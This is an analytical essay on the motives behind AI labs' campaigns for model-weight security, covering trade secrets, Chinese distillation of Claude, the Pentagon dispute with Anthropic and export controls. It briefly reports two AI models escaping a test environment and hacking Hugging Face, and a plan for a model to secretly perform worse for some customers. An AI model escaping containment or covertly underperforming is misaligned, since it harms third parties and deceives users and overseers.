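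A further reply is that a lab with secure weights can risk slowing down, but this matters only if the lab would do so. Mowshowitz doubts that leaders will often be willing to use up their whole lead, and he takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic won't pace development on its own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no lab can risk slowing down alone. The reply is stronger under an international agreement, because without secure weights, a country outside the agreement could steal the best model and continue from there.

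Fear of misuse is a fairly direct reason to support securing model weights. Someone who mainly fears an AI race, or AI that escapes human control, would also have to believe that the leading lab would use its lead for safety.

### How well the requests fit the fear

A lab that feared catastrophe would want its rivals' weights protected too, since a competitor's stolen model is just as dangerous. Amodei's June 2026 call for strong weight security at every developer of advanced models fits this well. He also wanted these companies to undergo regular mock attacks and work with the government against "major threat actors". A lab with this fear would also guard against insiders, as Anthropic did with its 2023 rule that no one should be able to reach critical systems alone.

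Fear of catastrophe fits the evidence less well for the highest levels of security. A lab that mainly fears an authoritarian superpower should want SL5, but Amodei did not name a level in June, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not aim that high. Anthropic may have been realistic, since nobody could yet reach SL5. But a lab with that fear could still have said publicly how far short it was and asked for a deadline.

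The June proposals also included a government power to block the release of dangerous models. Amodei limited this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Weak security was not a ground for blocking a model, and blocking a model's release wouldn't stop a thief from taking it beforehand. In November he proposed that the law also consider whether a model's security had kept pace, which is closer to what we would expect if fear of catastrophe were the motive.

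People who fear AI itself need protection against their own models as well as against thieves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan quotes OpenAI as saying it then encrypted the unreleased model and cut off researchers' access to it. A company that feared its own models would take these steps, but so would one worried about lawsuits.

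The people who most fear catastrophe may see little point in security. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the signatories of Pacing the Frontier for mentioning security measures at all, because he thinks such measures would be futile once AI was rapidly improving itself. A lab that prioritises security presumably thinks the danger is serious but that ordinary institutions can still contain it.

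Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose staff made up 47% of the letter's signatories on its first day. There is less evidence that fear drove OpenAI's or Google's security advocacy.

### When a sincere belief is also convenient

Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement" for Anthropic, presenting it as the only lab publicly expressing concern. That can be true even if he believes every word, because people tend to accept arguments that justify what they already do.

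Amodei argues that if one company doesn't build AI, others will do so nearly as fast, which is his reply to why someone who puts the risk of human extinction at 10% or more might not stop building it. If he is right, a careful lab does good by staying ahead, and securing its weights helps it do so. Each step in this argument may be correct, but each also suits a company that wants to grow. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic in its S-1 made self-improving AI the core of its business plan, although the signatories of Pacing the Frontier feared this development most.

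Convenient beliefs can arise through selection. Researchers who think building frontier models is wrong don't apply to Anthropic, and those who think AI is harmless have less reason to prefer it to other labs. The company is left with people who think AI is dangerous and still want to build it. Trask's count is consistent with this. Employees of all three companies profit from AI, but Anthropic's were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. But Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, so some of its employees may have followed his example.

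Self-persuasion, by contrast, changes the beliefs of people already at the lab. An executive who needs investors, recruits and a reason to keep going may come to believe the account of the danger that is most useful to them. When security becomes expensive, people who joined because of their fear should stay afraid and accept the cost, while people who talked themselves into being afraid should start to think the danger is exaggerated.

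The evidence that fear of catastrophe motivated Amodei is mixed. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and in July he signed a letter asking for the means to pace it. He may have been responding to new evidence, as AI progress was accelerating. But supporting pacing also carried less competitive risk by then, because his main competitor endorsed it too. His January list of those who might abuse powerful AI is harder to explain by self-interest, because it included AI companies. He wrote that they deserve a lot of scrutiny, which does little to help a company that markets itself as the trustworthy one.

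The origin of the fear doesn't matter to the counterfactual test, but it affects how far observers can rely on the fear. A belief that grew out of a company's interests may last only as long as it serves them, so a government that relies on fear alone to make the labs protect their weights risks losing that protection when the labs' interests change.

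## Protecting trade secrets

Even a lab that didn't fear a disaster would have a commercial reason to protect its weights, because they are what it sells. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. Labs also have a commercial reason to protect their training methods. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power and fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, in which the loss L falls toward a minimum c as the computing power C grows. Developing such a method takes many experiments, but a competitor who learned the details could skip most of them. OpenAI published the general formula but not its training method.

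### What the law requires of a secret's owner

Trade-secret law is probably a lab's best legal protection for such assets. A patent would require the lab to publish its methods, and copyright covers only works of human authorship. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by lawyers for the investment firm Variant, argues that copyright probably doesn't cover weights, because a training process, not a person, sets the numbers. Variant has a stake in the question, since it invests in technology meant to make people less dependent on a few large companies.

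US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner must usually also show that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation. A competitor does not break this law by buying a product fairly and taking it apart to learn how it works.

A lab with careless security could therefore have its weights stolen and then lose the lawsuit over the theft. But courts require only reasonable measures, so a lab can probably meet the legal standard with security well below SL5.

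The value of trade secrets explains a lab's security spending well, up to the point where spending more would no longer benefit the lab, but it explains public advocacy less well. A lab can encrypt its weights and vet its staff without involving Congress, and it can protect its own secrets even if its rivals protect theirs badly.

A purely commercial lab might, however, want a minimum security standard for everyone, especially if its rivals' models are nearly as good as its own. Suppose three labs sell equally good models, and a foreign company steals one from the lab with the weakest security and sells access at a tenth of the price. All three labs lose customers, and the two careful ones have partly wasted their security budgets. This commercial motive makes Amodei's request for strong security for model weights at every advanced developer somewhat weaker evidence of fear.

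Advocacy can also bring a lab help that it can't buy. A lab sees suspicious traffic on its own servers, but intelligence agencies may know who is behind it. Labs could also learn from attacks on each other, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes how uncertainty about antitrust law limits what they share. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies issued a statement to reassure companies that exchanged information about cyberattacks, and a similar statement on AI would help the labs. Only governments can imprison thieves or impose sanctions on their backers, and only courts and lawmakers can decide whether distillation counts as theft.

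### Secrecy at OpenAI

OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI mainly wanted to stop commercial rivals from quickly copying its work. He said safety would become an important reason later, once models could easily do great harm.

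Sutskever's remark is better evidence than most statements of motive because he admitted to the less flattering motive. Competition was apparently enough to make OpenAI secretive at the time. But he was explaining why OpenAI published so little, not why it later asked governments for security measures.

OpenAI began tightening its internal security in 2024 and sped up the effort after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. That July, the Financial Times reported stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The Decoder reports that the measures included biometric access controls and keeping internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a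 connection. They also included a practice called information tenting, under which employees could discuss a project only with colleagues who had clearance for it.

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, but measures such as biometric locks and tenting do little to prevent that, because a distiller needs only the answers that any customer can get. These measures protect instead against spies and talkative employees. Perhaps DeepSeek's success made OpenAI realise how much a competitor could gain from its methods, whatever DeepSeek had taken.

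The timing fits the trade-secret explanation, but a lab that feared Chinese misuse of AI would also have reacted to a strong Chinese model. Keeping systems offline protects weights, which serves both motives. Tenting fits commercial secrecy somewhat better, because it mainly protects ideas. A terrorist would need a working model rather than an idea, though a rival state could use the idea to build one.

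### The theft of Google's secrets

The criminal case against former Google engineer Linwei Ding indicates how an American court may treat someone who steals AI secrets. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began taking files three years later, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In 2023 he founded a company in China called Zhisuan. According to Business Today (2026), prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents included plans to replicate and improve Google's computing platform.

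In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an official calling the crime "a calculated breach of trust". In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

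Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to its financing under a law against significant theft of American trade secrets, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

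If a thief can expect less than a year in prison, labs have a commercial reason to ask for tougher penalties and for help in catching spies early. But the trade-secret explanation doesn't easily account for Google, which was the victim in this case yet has campaigned less visibly for weight security than Anthropic has. A company's experience of theft therefore doesn't predict how visibly it campaigns for security.

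### The campaign against distillation

The labs' complaints about distillation fit the trade-secret explanation much better. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work and of using new methods to evade detection.

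Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of extracting abilities from the company's Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
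| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating software tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers, who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

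Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of a request, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A single request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, could look harmless. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced examples for teaching another model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as rewards in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

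Outsiders can't check the metadata, but Anthropic wasn't the only company making such claims. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress in April 2026 that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation. Accusations from several companies watching separate systems are more convincing than one company's, although the companies all gain from making them. The US government backed the companies in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory about the campaigns. The agencies named six developers, including the three Anthropic had first accused, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

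It is less certain how much the Chinese developers gained. The three agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy, and Anthropic wrote that their advances depended on it "in significant part". By October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, however, that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. A count of exchanges is evidence that someone tried to copy a model, but it doesn't measure how much those exchanges improved the copy.

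### Why the labs want officials to call it theft

American officials soon began to describe distillation as theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, announced in April 2026 that foreign entities were running campaigns "to steal American AI", MeriTalk reported. In a memo to agency heads, he promised to share intelligence with the labs and to consider ways to hold the distillers accountable. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described this as the first major US response to the companies' complaints.

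Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual-property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Techdirt reports that after the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of "theft" and raised the possibility of sanctions. Anthropic had meanwhile accused Alibaba, in a letter to a Senate committee, of the largest distillation campaign against Anthropic so far.

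The legal position is much less clear. A distiller never accesses the weights, so a lab that sues over trade secrets has to argue that millions of its model's answers are effectively a substitute for the secret behind them. According to Variant, no court has accepted this argument. Fraudulent accounts help the lab's case, because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. At least one federal appeals court has also held that using bots to gather more data than anyone could collect by hand can be improper.

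The lab's case is weaker if a customer with a valid account sells past conversations to a distiller. The customer may have broken the terms of service, but the distiller never agreed to them and may not have deceived anyone. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) also describes purchases of other people's conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks. Even if Anthropic won a judgment against a Chinese company, it could rarely enforce it.

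A lab therefore has a better chance of protecting this property through political advocacy than through a lawsuit, which makes it easier to explain the advocacy by commercial motives. A bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions against them. The Next Web dates its introduction to 15 April 2026, less than two months after Anthropic's accusation.

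*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports, however, that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Days later the State Department used the trade-secrets law to punish the companies linked to Ding. If officials treated distillation as theft of trade secrets in the legal sense too, they might be able to use the same law against DeepSeek or MiniMax.

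### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics reply that the labs built their own models from other people's work. The Independent's *Anthropic accuses other companies of ‘distilling’ its Claude AI* (2026) reported this response within days of Anthropic's accusation. Techdirt argues that distillation, like training on books, is a form of learning, not theft.

Critics can cite the labs' own legal arguments against them. When authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books, the company defended training as fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The court accepted that defence for the training itself, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the claims about pirated copies. When Reddit sued it for collecting posts in breach of the site's terms, Anthropic argued that federal copyright law overrode those terms. A federal court rejected that argument in March 2026 and sent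 the case back to a state court. To enforce its own terms, Anthropic would now have to argue that copyright law does not override them. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reports that OpenAI asked the White House in 2025 to protect AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material.

A lab could fairly answer that reading a public web page is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names, but Reddit also alleges that Anthropic evaded safeguards and access restrictions. The labs' record makes it hard to believe that they object on principle to taking other people's work. They may still object to losing their own, or fear what the copies could do.

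Anthropic's main reply is that distilled models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Kratsios made a similar point in his memo, according to ASIS International. Training a model on a novel without paying wrongs the author but doesn't spread weapons knowledge. A lab can therefore be right about safeguards even if it is hypocritical about property.

The argument about lost safeguards is imprecise, though. Distillation creates a new model, and its developer decides what that model will refuse to do. A company that trains a model from scratch can leave out safeguards just as easily. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to produce replies that steered away from politically sensitive subjects, so distillers can evidently teach restraint when they want to. Distillation adds to the danger by giving a developer with few safeguards a capable model sooner and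 more cheaply. Asia Times reported that Kratsios conceded the copies don't match the original's full performance, which limits this harm.

Techdirt doubts that action against distillation has anything to do with safety. It argues that if the government tested every capable model before release, as Amodei also proposes, it would catch dangerous abilities however the developer had obtained them, so action against distillation only hinders cheaper competitors. But an American test can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights abroad or giving a model to the Chinese army, so slowing distillation could reduce the danger even with testing in place.

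Still, Anthropic's list of what the developers took suggests commercial harm. They sought Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools, which Anthropic called its "most differentiated capabilities". Anthropic didn't report that they had asked about pathogens or weapons, although coding skill also helps hackers.

### Distillation by an American competitor

Anthropic's reaction to distillation by an American company would help distinguish a commercial motive from concern about misuse. Suppose a US company with good safeguards secretly trained its model on Claude's answers. Anthropic could lose as many customers as it would to a Chinese company, but the danger of misuse would be much smaller. If Anthropic complained to Congress as loudly as it would about a Chinese company, that would be strong evidence that it was protecting its property.

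Anthropic's terms of service bar customers from using Claude to train competing models, with no exception for careful competitors. A lab that cared only about safeguards would not need such a broad ban. But Anthropic named only Chinese developers in its February accusation and presented the matter as a national security issue.

Future lobbying may provide a better test of the labs' motives. Variant says that Thinking Machines, an American company, distilled open Chinese models to build its Inkling model, and expects the frontier labs to lobby against American companies that use Chinese models. These companies answer to American law and can add their own safeguards, so it would be hard to attribute a campaign against them to fear of misuse.

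The remedy a lab would accept is also evidence of its motive. A licence fee would compensate the lab for its lost property but wouldn't make the copied model safer. A lab that feared misuse should object less to a distiller that tested its model and added safeguards, even if the distiller paid nothing.

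## Winning military, government and corporate customers

A lab that does not expect a theft may still profit from a reputation for good security, because some customers share secrets only with suppliers they trust.

### How security wins contracts

A lawyer who asks a model to summarise a contract sends the contract to the lab's servers, or to a cloud company that runs the model. Banks and ministries therefore check a supplier's security before they buy. Large companies usually ask for an independent audit. US agencies normally require a cloud service to pass FedRAMP, the government's common security review, and the Pentagon adds its own requirements, which are strictest for classified information. Work on classified networks also requires staff with security clearances.

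These approvals are slow and expensive to get, so a lab that has them is ahead of one that doesn't. It can extend its lead by persuading the government to demand more. In 2023, Anthropic suggested federal purchasing rules as a way to raise security across the industry. Such rules would favour labs that already complied.

However, customers mainly want protection for their own data, and a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't get customers' conversations with it. Many measures, such as strict access controls, protect both, but a lab that only wanted to reassure a bank could advertise these measures without mentioning weight theft. An army has more reason to care about weight theft, because an enemy with a copy of the model could search it for inputs that make it fail, then use them against the army's version. The wish to win customers therefore explains labs' advocacy for weight security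 better if those customers are military.

### OpenAI's path to the Pentagon

Critics who think the labs wanted defence contracts point mostly to OpenAI. In January 2024 it removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director who had warned of Chinese theft of AI, to its board. That December it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defence against drones. A month earlier, Anthropic had arranged to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Amazon and the software company Palantir. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

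The labs campaigned for stronger security before they won contracts, as would be expected if they were seeking customers. But the same order would be likely without that motive, because models improved quickly after 2023 and armies would probably have wanted them even if no lab had mentioned security.

Two details fit this explanation badly. OpenAI promised to protect its weights in July 2023, when its own rules still barred military use. It may have had civilian agencies in mind, or already been planning to change the rules, but the sequence of events isn't evidence of either. The Pentagon also gave xAI, which was not one of the seven companies that made the 2023 commitments, the same maximum award as Anthropic, which had lobbied for them. The Pentagon apparently didn't reward advocacy, although a lab could still have hoped that it would.

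### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 Anthropic had to choose between its military business and its own usage rules. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute. In January the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept.

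Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote in a public statement that officials had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so he knew of the threat when he refused.

The government ended a contract with Anthropic, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models.

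According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), officials also told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with Anthropic. This threatened Anthropic more than losing the Pentagon as a customer did, because many large companies do some military work. Amazon, for example, sells cloud services to the Pentagon, invests in Anthropic, and runs Claude for many of its users.

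### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Anthropic's brief (2026) identifies both laws by their sections in the US Code.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
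| Law the Pentagon used | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Reason | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and gave it no proper hearing | The Pentagon had good grounds to see a security risk |
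| Effect | Ends the wider campaign against Anthropic, but the Pentagon may still stop buying Claude | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had already criticised the Pentagon in a 43-page ruling in March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). In her August decision, she called the Pentagon's actions "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", according to a CNN passage quoted by the military blogger CDR Salamander in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

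The judges in Washington were more deferential. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that they declined to intervene in April even though they thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". At the May hearing, judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas and Rao formed the majority in September, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

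The courts reached different results, but both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. The government had made this argument to the appeals court after losing in August, calling the designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

Both cases may continue. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive. It also argued that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In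 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman announced on 27 February that the Pentagon would use OpenAI's models on its classified network. He said the agreement reflected OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its view that humans must be responsible for the use of force.

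OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected and relied on existing law and technical safeguards to prevent the uses it opposed. After criticism, it added explicit language about surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI was more willing than Anthropic to meet the Pentagon's terms, yet it has campaigned less to protect model weights. If labs campaigned mainly to win military contracts, we would expect OpenAI to have campaigned more than Anthropic. But two companies are a small sample, and OpenAI may have chosen other ways to win the same customers.

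### Whether the contracts mattered

Amodei's refusal to sign is strong evidence that Anthropic, at least in 2026, did not put contracts before everything else, because a lab that did would have signed.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is weak evidence about why the company advocated for security, because the dispute was over what the Pentagon could do with Claude, not over who might steal it. Anthropic accepted most military uses and signed a $200 million contract in 2025. It could have campaigned for security partly to win such work, and only later found that there were two uses it would refuse even if that meant losing the work.

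From March, Anthropic's calls for security could hardly win it any Pentagon contracts, but it kept making them. In June Amodei asked for a law requiring strong security for model weights, and in November the company delayed a training run partly to improve its own weight security. If military sales had been the main motive, its advocacy should have faded. But Anthropic could still sell to companies and civilian agencies, and it may have hoped that talk of security would repair its standing in Washington.

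Ben Thompson gives a less flattering reason for the refusal in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published in his newsletter Stratechery. He argues that Anthropic wants the final say over how anyone uses its AI. He cites the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, when the company said the model would secretly perform worse for customers who used it to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic soon changed this to openly switching those customers to a weaker model. Thompson thinks the episode proved some of the Pentagon's defenders right, because it showed that Anthropic could and would alter a product without telling the buyer.

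If Thompson is right, the refusal is evidence against winning contracts as a motive, but not necessarily evidence of concern for other people. His example also shows why a lab's idea of security may not appeal to an army. The lab wants to keep control of its model to prevent misuse, but an army wants a model that the supplier can't alter or switch off during a war.

### How much government business is worth

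Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), which reports on a copy of the prospectus seen by Reuters. By comparison, SpaceX told its investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business. Even if Anthropic had received the full $200 million Pentagon award in the third quarter of 2026, the award would have made up only about 1.2% of that quarter's $16.8 billion in revenue.

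Income on this scale can't explain much of Anthropic's behavior in 2026. It could explain more of the company's behavior in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller and $200 million would have transformed its finances. The government's ban may also have lowered the share.

Anthropic is still pursuing these customers. On 27 October, a day after its S-1 became public, it announced a 40% discount for federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 government organisations use Claude and gives the expected savings as $1 billion. If every purchase gets the full discount, agencies would pay $1.5 billion for usage with a list price of $2.5 billion. That $1.5 billion is more than seven times the maximum value of the Pentagon award. Anthropic's *Partnerships* also lists a pledge, made earlier in October, of $150 million over three years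 to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery.

The government's opinion of a lab can also influence private buyers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the February ban and the Pentagon's designation might cause "material revenue losses" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also said customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Government approval can presumably attract private buyers too, so good relations with the government are probably worth more to Anthropic than its direct sales to agencies suggest.

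### Selling safety to companies

Corporate customers matter far more to Anthropic's revenue than military or government ones, and its S-1 presents safety as something that attracts them. The company has a reason to tell investors this, since they might otherwise see safety as a cost.

Sales figures give the claim only limited support. In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The dispute evidently didn't drive away most companies, and standing up to the Pentagon may have impressed some, but customers may simply have preferred Claude's work.

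The third quarter partly supports that simpler reading. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. He attributes the slowdown partly to models that customers disliked and to stronger competition from OpenAI. Anthropic was as outspoken about safety as before, so the quality of its models probably affected sales more than its position on safety did.

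Mowshowitz also notes that when Anthropic launched Fable, it began storing all customers' data for 30 days, even for companies it had promised to store nothing for. Anthropic said it needed the records to stop people from bypassing the model's safeguards. The policy made Claude less attractive to the customers who care most about confidentiality, so a lab that used safety only to win business would be unlikely to adopt it unless it had another use for the data. Thompson suspects that Anthropic has one. The company said it would not train on the stored conversations, but he expects it to start if few customers leave, because the conversations are so valuable for improving models.

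Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that only they take the dangers of superintelligence seriously enough. In his view, this belief gives them a justification for one profitable decision after another. He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and has often been right.

Thompson's argument doesn't apply to every decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its safety positions could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The company's limits on military use had already hurt its business. Calling for better weight security is less likely to do so, because few customers would object to it.

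Serving customers can make model weights harder to protect. Many companies want to reach a model through the cloud provider they already use, and armies want it on their own classified networks. Each additional network that holds the weights gives thieves another target, even if it is well guarded. A lab that mainly feared theft would turn down some sales to limit the number of copies. The labs have mostly chosen to offer their models on the networks customers use. In 2023 OpenAI shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, but by 2026 it was preparing to run models on the Pentagon's network. Anthropic plans to extend its government discount to purchases through cloud providers.

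## Alignment with hostility to China in Washington

Labs that want the government's help preventing theft have to interest officials in the problem, and many officials in Washington worry about China. The labs may share the belief that China must not lead in AI, or they may talk about China because it persuades officials. A lab that holds the belief can be expected to keep to it when the government disagrees, while one that talks about China only to persuade can be expected to adapt its language to whoever is in office, use it to support unrelated requests and drop it when it causes trouble. A lab can also have both motives, since it can hold the belief and still choose its words to persuade officials.

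### How a theft could cancel a lead in chips

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that if China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might take the lead by devoting more of it to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, and they might use it to build still better AI and make a temporary lead last. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

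Theft of model weights would undermine this plan, though the essay doesn't discuss it. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. Suppose chip controls limit a Chinese developer to a $1 billion training run while an American lab spends $10 billion. The Chinese developer can match the American model once the cost has fallen tenfold, which takes log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years. Stealing the weights as soon as the American lab finishes training would eliminate that delay.

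A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and the American lab regains its lead with its next model unless someone steals that too. But chip controls may also increase the incentive to steal, because they can keep a developer from training its own frontier model. Anyone who wants the controls to work therefore has a good reason to want secure weights.

Altman made the connection explicit in a Washington Post article in July 2024, which described how companies and governments could ensure that "democratic AI" prevails over "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). He thought the United States had to get four things right, and he put security first, so that hackers could not steal model weights and training data. He also called the weights intellectual property, so the article fits the trade-secret explanation as well.

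Critics doubt that the United States can stay ahead by denying technology to others. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that China narrowed the gap during three years of chip restrictions, which may have pushed its developers to build cheaper models and give them away. Amodei responded to an earlier version of this objection by saying that DeepSeek's chips seemed to be a mix of chips that Washington had not yet banned, chips bought before a ban, and smuggled chips. He took this as a reason to close the loopholes.

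Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. If he was right, a stolen model would save a Chinese developer months rather than years, unless the gap grew again.

### OpenAI's filing on DeepSeek

In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan, headed by a quotation from one of President Trump's executive orders. OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data or to manipulate its models.

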